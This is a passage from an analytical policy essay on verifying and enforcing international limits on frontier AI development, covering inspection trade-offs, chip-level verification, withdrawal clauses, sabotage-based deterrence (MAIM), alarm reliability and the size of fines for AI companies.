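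Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real monitoring would sometimes lead to false accusations, as happened to Iraq before 2003. If a complying country faced a 1% chance of a false accusation each month, it would have a 30% chance of at least one during a 36-month pause. The model also covers only a single round of decisions, although repeated renewals could make cooperation easier.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how good the monitoring is. A country that pauses while its rival cheats gets R at best, and only if it detects the cheating in time, so it does better by racing too. Monitoring can make an agreement possible, but the countries still have to expect each other to keep it.

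### Inspections also give away secrets

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that expense usually negligible compared with the cost of weapons and war. They think the serious drawback is that inspectors learn about things the treaty doesn't cover.

In their model, a state that agrees to limit its weapons can either open itself to inspection or stay closed and leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. A deal has to reveal enough to reassure the rival, but not so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring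 would never have to be perfect. If they also reveal too much about a state's weaknesses, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

In Gan's example, suppose that what one country learns as an inspector raises the value of its own breakout from 3.2 to 4. Deterring that country would then take a 50% chance of discovery, or 0.058 findings per month. The countries would accept at most 0.056, so the inspections would make the agreement impossible.

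Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so any limit on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

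American negotiators had a similar experience in the 1980s, when they proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty. They then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets. The talks succeeded after both sides settled for narrower inspections.

Coe and Vaynman use the same trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its banned weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was helping his opponents, and inspectors who visited his palaces could have learned how to reach him. American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding weapons.

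There is good evidence that governments worried about their secrets, but it is harder to show that they would have signed a treaty without that worry. Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided without it, but the United States invaded even after inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme.

### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument over the amount of monitoring was about a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and had lowered that to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

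The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, records that Khrushchev thought more than three inspections amounted to spying. The two governments disagreed about what the American offer had been. The US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets understood him to mean two to four. Khrushchev liked the idea of unmanned seismic stations, but Kennedy replied that his scientists would need many more than the two or three on offer.

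In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on the ground, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither three nor seven inspections a year came from a technical calculation. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. A calculation would have had to start from the number of suspicious tremors. If there were 20 a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. If better seismographs cut the list to eight tremors, three inspections would have a 38% chance. Chip records and power data could similarly shorten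 the list of suspicious AI sites. Inspectors could then make fewer visits, which would also expose fewer secrets.

A state can also exploit a fixed quota by counting the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game devised by Melvin Dresher in 1962, in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over many periods. The simplest case has two months and one inspection, and the state gains one point if it cheats undetected and loses one if it is caught. The state can safely cheat in the second month if the inspector visited in the first, or in the first month if the inspector always waits. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first month with a probability of one third, but the state still gains a third of a point on average.

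An inspector who announces the odds of an inspection in advance and sticks to them can deter the state from cheating, but only while inspections remain. Negotiators should therefore avoid a quota that the state can see inspectors use up. They could instead have a lottery decide each month whether to inspect, so that another visit is always possible. The monthly rate in Gan's model also keeps another visit possible.

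### Checks that reveal less

Whether AI resembles battleships or aircraft factories depends on what inspectors need to see. Satellite images can show large data centres but not the work done inside them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. War on the Rocks uses it to place AI chips between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

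One response is to design checks that reveal only whether a party is complying. The INF Treaty used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose something similar for AI. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would sign statements about the chip's work. A statement might confirm that the chip took no part in a training run above the limit, without disclosing the model or the data. The owner would know what each statement contained and could refuse to provide it.

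Both sides would have to trust the second processor. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so China would be unlikely to accept an American design on trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design the processor together, or that each side supplies one and the device locks if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling would therefore protect better against a large secret training run than against theft of a finished model, which might take only one sabotaged device.

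War on the Rocks raises the harder objection that even statements that reveal no code or data form a pattern over time. A rival could combine them with satellite images and hiring records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. It could also store the statements and analyse them again with better AI. Progress in AI would thus help inspectors both detect cheating and learn secrets.

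The article recommends "filterability", which means the inspected country should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. It describes this as unproven against a determined state. Negotiators could reduce how much the country reveals by asking for fewer and simpler statements, such as a monthly yes or no for a whole data centre, but inspectors would then have less information to work with when something looked wrong.

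### Verifying what chips do, or controlling it

The same hardware could enforce a limit as well as verify it. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips only report what they have done, and governments respond to a breach themselves. In the second, chips cannot run forbidden work at all, and changing the rules takes digital signatures from all or most of the parties, so no government could leave overnight.

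Chips that enforce a treaty's limits could give the first defector a bigger advantage than chips that only report how they are used, even though enforcement sounds safer. A country that secretly finds a way around the locks can advance its AI while every other country's chips stay locked, and it could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. If the chips only report, a country that discovers a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction.

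Aarne and Petrie express the difference with a simple condition. Let a compliant world be worth 1 to each country, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. Complying is better than defecting first if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1.

They suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. With those values, complying is better as long as the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. The next table uses invented chances of winning to show how the two agreements could fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

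| | Chips only report | Chips enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| How others respond to a breach | Use their own chips freely at once | First find a way to unlock their chips |
| First defector's chance of winning | 55% | 80% |
| Value of defecting (complying is worth 1) | 0.74 | 1.08 |

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless breaking the rules for even a few hours could bring a decisive advantage. In that case, no response would be fast enough. Gan's figures also support responding quickly. If it took two months to unlock the chips, the agreement would lose eight of its 18.9 months.

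The 74% threshold depends on treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.5, defecting would be less risky and the threshold would drop to 61%. A verification agreement leaves many unrestricted chips in place, so if it collapsed, the race that followed could be very fast.

As a compromise, chips could report on most work and block only a few clearly dangerous kinds. They could also need a regularly renewed licence to operate. If a government claimed to have lost some chips, the other parties could insist that nobody renew the licences for those chips. That would make it harder to build up a hidden stock by reporting chips as missing, provided that nobody could bypass the licence requirement.

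### End dates and ways out

Governments that agree to restrict AI also give up its benefits, so they will want to know how the agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews earlier arms and environmental treaties and finds none that specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

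Finke assumes a cap on training compute and compares several conditions for raising it.

| Condition for raising the cap | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute whether it has passed | Says nothing about safety, and developers can prepare to race |
| No serious AI incidents | Easy to observe | Somebody could cause an incident to keep the cap, and weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones |
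| A joint international AI project | Leaves one developer that can proceed carefully | Needs unusual cooperation, and one state could block it |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | Addresses the actual danger | Experts disagree about how much is enough |

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. This postpones the hardest question, which is when to relax the cap, but keeps the cap in force while researchers work on it.

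Five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in either of Gan's main cases. Shorter terms might be easier to enforce. In Gan's calibration, a pause of less than 12 months would end before a follower that cheated from the first day could catch up. Governments could renew the pause after checking that monitoring was still good enough. But each renewal would give somebody a chance to refuse, and developers would keep preparing for the pause to end.

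Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, and the main worry is that a country outside the agreement will suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. If there were no such country, Finke would leave the clause out, because members of other treaties have disputed withdrawals, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

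A legal way to withdraw can also reduce cheating, since a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the rules in secret. But a member that already has data centres does not need four months to build one, and could start a forbidden training run on the day it gives notice. The treaty should therefore keep its limits and inspections in force until the notice period ends.

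## Deciding what follows when a violation is found

A country caught breaking an AI treaty can stay in the treaty, deny the charge and keep its data centres running while it waits to see what the other members do. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the reaction. In January 1961 he put the question "after detection—what?" to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs*.

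### Why getting even is a weak threat

Iklé considered four kinds of reaction to a violation: world opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might respond politically, restore the military position it would have had without the treaty, or go further and leave the violator worse off. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured government might avoid sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

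Restoring the old position is also a weak deterrent. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." If the worst outcome is the arms race that would have happened without the agreement, the cheater risks losing only the benefit it gets from the agreement.

In Gan's example from the previous section (payoffs of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1.0 for racing), a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a country. Deterring a country that minds the race less, and would get 2.3 from it, takes a 78% chance. If the response goes beyond restoration and leaves the cheater with nothing, 22% is enough. All these figures assume that the others will act on a finding. If the country in the original example thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, the required chance of discovery doubles to 64%.

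Iklé therefore wanted governments to show in advance that they would make a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of military competition. Governments have seldom managed to do this. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime in the offending country. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) studied violations that nobody disputed, and even those took years to deal with.

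One reason is that a breach rarely threatens every member. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. Similarly, a covert American AI project would alarm the Chinese government more than the Dutch government, but an embargo on chipmaking equipment would need Dutch help.

### Comparing the possible responses

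The ratings below are rough judgements about a dispute between two nuclear-armed powers.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the responder | Can the responder undo it? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days | May expose intelligence sources | No, though people forget | Low |
| Sanctions | Weeks to impose, often years to work | Lost trade | Yes | Low |
| Loss of chip supply | Immediate for new chips, slow for existing stocks | Lost sales and counter-embargoes | Yes | Moderate |
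| Resuming development | Weeks to months | Money and a higher risk of catastrophe | Partly, since researchers keep what they learn | Low at first, then rising |
| Sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | Uses up secret access to the target | Partly, if the target can rebuild | Moderate to high |
| Force | Hours to days | Lives and possible retaliation | No | Very high |

Sanctions have sometimes had an effect. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping bring North Korea to a nuclear deal in the 1990s, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

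Chip supply is a more promising target because so few companies make advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years. But an embargo wouldn't stop a hidden project that already has its chips, and would mostly hurt the rest of the violating country's AI industry.

### When a threat to resume development is believable

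When a rival cheats on a pause, a government will resume development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk of racing. Otherwise it does better to stay paused, and a rival that understands this can ignore its threat to resume.

In Gan's example, a country that resumes racing recovers an equal share of strategic control, worth 2 if it survives. It has a 60% chance of surviving when both sides race, so the recovered share is worth 1.2. Racing reduces its payoff by 0.6 compared with pausing, and the extra 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk reduce it by another 0.2. The country gains 0.4 overall, so its threat to resume is believable. If racing carried a 60% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, the recovered share would be worth only 0.8 and the reductions would total 1.0, so the country would lose 0.2 by resuming and its threat would not be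 believable.

The governments most afraid of advanced AI are therefore the least able to deter others by threatening to build it. They could more believably threaten a smaller step, such as raising the cap on training just enough to match what the violator has done.

### Would leaders who fear extinction use force?

Researchers at MIRI, which proposed the treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, expect fear to make a different threat credible. They argue that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would do almost anything to stop it. Such leaders would threaten to destroy other countries' AI infrastructure unless those countries accepted monitoring, even if an attack might provoke military retaliation. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took this position in *TIME* in 2023, writing that members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter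 by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

The argument depends on how afraid leaders are. Suppose a president thinks a rival's project has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing it would cut that to 10% but carry a 5% chance of a nuclear war half as bad as extinction. Bombing removes 20 percentage points of extinction risk and adds the equivalent of 2.5, so it looks worthwhile. If the president puts the original chance at 3% and bombing would cut it to 1%, the attack removes only 2 points, less than the 2.5 it adds, and isn't worth the risk.

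Few leaders are that afraid today, and the threat would deter a rival only if the rival knew the president was that afraid. An air force also cannot bomb a covert site until somebody has found it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage might stop a project at less risk than bombing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang is a technology entrepreneur. They claim that great powers would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it.

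Under deterrence, states would watch each other's AI projects and respond to any that looked threatening. They would start with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, they would move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this should conclude that a bid for dominance would fail, and not attempt one.

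Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think MAIM can work as long as a government expects sabotage, even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

For the arrangement to work, states must be able to see and reach rival projects, and they must tell each other which kinds of work they would attack and how they would escalate. They should also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss inspections and joint off-switches that could make the balance more stable. The simplest version needs no treaty, but sabotage could also be the penalty for breaking one.

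A state must also believe that a rival's success would be disastrous. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that this depends on the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China has little reason to risk a war, however capable both become.

### Would losing the project be enough of a penalty?

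Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses the same thing whether it stops its project voluntarily or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In Gan's example, if sabotage returned the cheater to the pause and wasted 0.1 of investment, leaving it with a payoff of 2.4, sabotage would need about an 88% chance of success to deter cheating.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Deterrence would then need broader punishment, which carries more risk of war.

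Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on defences that could have gone to research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a race, but a treaty meant to prevent a breakout has to do more than delay one.

### Where would the red line be?

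Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a developer could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research on their successors without human help. They expect this to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

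MIRI considers the proposed line for sabotage too late, since a few weeks of automated research might be enough to gain a decisive lead. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training. Foreign spies would find it even harder to predict. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry it out. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, around chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute.

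MIRI has the better argument. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so outsiders would have trouble telling when the last human stopped contributing. Outsiders could identify an undeclared building full of chips much sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

### Hardened projects, escalation and mistaken attacks

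A state that expects sabotage can disperse its chips, isolate its networks or build underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

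Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most companies have lax security, and that fixing these weaknesses would put a project behind its competitors. Their argument is more convincing for the leading companies' sites than for a covert project. Ten thousand H100s draw only about 13 megawatts, and a state that has planned a breach for years can choose a protected site from the start.

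The critics worry more about escalation. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China might therefore rather risk American dominance than risk attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. They may be right that attitudes will change this way, but the American nuclear threat, which they cite as an example of successful ambiguity, would also discourage China from the cyberattacks on which MAIM relies.

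A state could also attack because of a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM needs states to observe each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study ambiguous evidence and fear acting too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and agreed steps and better inspections would reduce it. Their argument holds for a version of MAIM with good inspections, but one that relies on spies would give states a reason to attack on poor evidence.

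Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up technologically and make its society harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. Both approaches could support a treaty, because a country that can withstand an AI-assisted attack loses less if it discovers a breach late. But Mazarr expects AI's advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly. If a sudden jump is possible, resilience may not protect a country that has fallen behind.

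Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, because a site protected from foreign attack is harder to sabotage if its owner cheats. Negotiators who want security against thieves and terrorists would need to rely on other penalties or give inspectors an agreed way to shut a site down.

### When both sides choose sabotage

MAIM is meant to make sabotage unnecessary, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in which sabotage still occurs. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, much as it was in MIRI's tabletop exercises.

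Root then adds repeated rounds, the chance of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes the contest less stable. But in the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition can support restraint while AGI still looks distant. Negotiators should therefore not assume that a long relationship will discourage sabotage.

In Root's model, cooperation can return if both countries face a danger that accumulates, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI weapons to others. If any sabotage adds to that danger, the danger works like the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model. When that cost is large enough, each country does best to cooperate if the other cooperates. It may still do best to sabotage if the other does, so each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other.

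### How much to trust an alarm

Before responding, a government has to judge how likely an alarm is to be real, which depends partly on how common cheating is. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 data centres with a test that flags 80% of the sites that break the limits and 5% of those that comply.

| | Breaches are rare | Breaches are common |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in breach | 20 | 300 |
| Sites in breach that the test flags | 16 | 240 |
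| Complying sites that the test flags | 49 | 35 |
| Chance that a flagged site is in breach | 25% | 87% |

The same test result is weak evidence of a breach where breaches are rare and strong evidence where they are common. If a second, independent test of equal quality also flags a site where breaches are rare, the chance of a breach there rises to 84%.

If a treaty deters well, breaches are rare and most alarms are false. Members may then stop acting on alarms, and potential cheats would eventually notice.

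How sure a government should be that a rival has cheated depends on the response it is considering. In Gan's example, resuming development gains 0.4 if the rival has cheated but loses 1.5 if it hasn't, so a government should resume only if it is at least 79% sure. Where breaches are rare, one alarm is not enough to reach that threshold, but two independent alarms are. An extra inspection might lose 0.05 if the rival is innocent and gain 0.2 if it is guilty. A single alarm would justify that inspection, because the government would need to be only 20% sure.

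False alarms also give countries less reason to comply. If a country that complies still faces a 30% chance that a false accusation will end the pause and restart the race, the chance of discovery needed to deter it from cheating rises from 32% to 52%.

Waiting for better evidence uses up the response window while governments argue. If the window is 12 months and they argue for six, only six months remain in which a discovery is useful. Monitoring would then have to find cheating twice as often, which is more monitoring than the two countries in Gan's example would pay for.

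### Making a response more credible

Treaty members can settle some of these arguments before anyone has cheated. They could agree to respond whenever they observe certain facts, such as a large unexplained shortfall in a member's chips, an undeclared site above a certain power draw, or the refusal of an inspection for more than a week. The accuser would then not have to prove what the chips were computing. A careful cheat would stay just below each threshold, so members should keep the right to respond to other evidence too.

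Some responses could start automatically unless members vote to stop them, as under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Automatic sanctions still need willing governments to enforce them. The renewable chip licences described earlier would depend less on such cooperation.

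Automatic responses are dangerous when an alarm is false, so they should be easy to reverse, such as more inspections, a halt to chip deliveries or a temporary suspension of licences. Resuming frontier development or attacking a site is hard to reverse and should require a deliberate decision.

Graded penalties give a violator a reason to stop. If the first proven breach ended the treaty, a government caught with a small hidden stock of chips would have nothing more to lose by using them. But escalating through four two-month steps would take eight months, which fits within Gan's 12-month window at the start of the pause but not within the 7.1-month window a year and a half later. Members could shorten the steps as the window shrinks, and skip some if they find a large project.

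The accuser's evidence also has to persuade countries that would rather not act. Iklé thought it should strike the public as authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts thinks the failure damaged American credibility for years, but adds that some governments find it easier to dispute evidence than to impose penalties.

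A neutral fact-finding body would make that excuse harder to use. A standing technical panel could examine evidence from both sides, visit the site and publish its findings by a fixed deadline. The Security Council is a poor choice for a dispute between the United States and China, because both have a veto. The panel should state how confident it is, since a 25% chance of a violation calls for a different response than an 87% chance. Governments would still decide on the penalty, but they would not have to agree on the facts first.

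## Setting penalties and rewards for companies

A government that catches a company breaking the law can fine it, take its products off the market or prosecute its managers. No treaty body can do anything like that to the United States or China, so companies ought to be easier to deter than states. But most fines that legislators have set for AI developers are small compared with what a company could earn by breaking the law.

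### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic rule in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment, p is the chance of conviction and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − pf. A fine then deters if its size times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. A breach that gains $1 billion and carries a 20% chance of a fine takes a fine of more than $5 billion to deter.

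By the same rule, a $2 billion fine would work if the chance were 50%. The rarer, larger fine costs the government less, because investigators need salaries while a fine only moves money from one owner to another. But Becker gives two reasons for caution about combining very few inspections with enormous fines. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. And offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, as studies of American felonies seemed to show. The founders of AI companies may like risk too.

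A fine, like the damages discussed earlier, cannot exceed what the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* credits Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals their entire wealth. If a start-up is worth $2 billion and has a 20% chance of getting caught, no fine can deter it from a breach that would gain it more than $400 million.

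### A fine that honest companies can live with

Regulators sometimes punish a company that has done nothing wrong, and companies can often choose whether to join an agreement. A model posted on an online forum in August 2026 extends Becker's rule to account for both. Its author has no formal training in game theory and presents the numbers as illustrative, but the algebra is correct.

A company can join an agreement and follow it, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside, which is worth 0. Following the rules beats cheating if

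fine > (gain + compliance cost − cost of hiding) / (chance of a sanction if cheating − chance if honest).

The compliance cost counts as part of the temptation because a cheat avoids paying it. The denominator contains a difference because an honest company runs some risk of a fine too, and only the extra risk from cheating deters. Joining beats staying outside if

fine < (membership value − compliance cost) / (chance of a sanction if honest).

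In the example, the amounts could be in billions of euros. A company gains 0.35 by cheating, while complying costs 0.20 and hiding a breach costs 0.10. A company that cheats has a 50% chance of being fined, and an honest company has a 6% chance. Membership is worth 0.48. The fine must be more than 0.45/0.44, or 1.02, to make complying better than cheating, and less than 0.28/0.06, or 4.67, to keep membership worthwhile for an honest company. The table shows how that range changes with the quality of enforcement.

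| Change to the example | Fine must exceed | Fine must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Cheats face a 25% chance of a sanction | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Cheats face a 12% chance | 7.50 | 4.67 (no fine works) |
| Honest companies face a 12% chance | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| Honest companies face a 20% chance | 1.50 | 1.40 (no fine works) |

Raising the fine can make up for weak detection only up to a point, after which honest companies would rather not join the agreement. The 12% in the third row is the yearly chance of discovery estimated earlier from four treaty breaches. If inspectors did no better against companies, no fine would make this agreement work.

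The upper bound matters most for voluntary agreements, because a company can escape a domestic law only by leaving the market. For an American developer under European law, the membership value is roughly the profit it makes in Europe.

### The fines now in law

| Law | Maximum fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2026 |
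| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |

The EU can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can raise, lower or cancel the fine. Under California's law, only the Attorney General can sue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for filing a report late and for ignoring the company's own safety framework. New York's act covers similar violations and gives private citizens no right to sue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*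 (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

Both states initially proposed larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of a model's training compute. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the penalties could have reached $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for each later one.

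One million dollars is about 0.006% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Ignoring a six-week limit might earn a company like Anthropic $1 billion to $4 billion in extra revenue, by the rough estimate given earlier. A court might count a long breach as many violations, but it would have to count a thousand for the fines to match even the lower figure.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher, at 3% of annual turnover. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine will be $1.5 billion. That fine would deter a $1 billion gain if the chance of paying it in full were above two-thirds, but it would not deter a $4 billion gain even if it were certain. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or $5 billion here, which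 would deter the $1 billion gain if the chance of paying in full were above 20%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the temptation because they measure gains in revenue rather than profit.

The percentage also applies to the previous financial year's turnover, so when a company's revenue is growing several-fold a year, the fine can be a small share of what it earns by the time the Commission decides.

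The state fines make more sense as penalties for missing paperwork. A company gains little by failing to publish a document, so a $1 million fine and some bad publicity are probably enough to make it publish. But that maximum is far too low to deter a company from skipping a test to stay ahead of a rival.

### What cheating cost Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that even a huge penalty may not deter a company if nobody expects it. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen eventually installed it in about 11 million cars.

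In 2013 a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to measure diesel exhaust on the road. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers published their results in May 2014, about six years after Volkswagen began selling the cars in America. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials about the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. The company confessed in September, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models.

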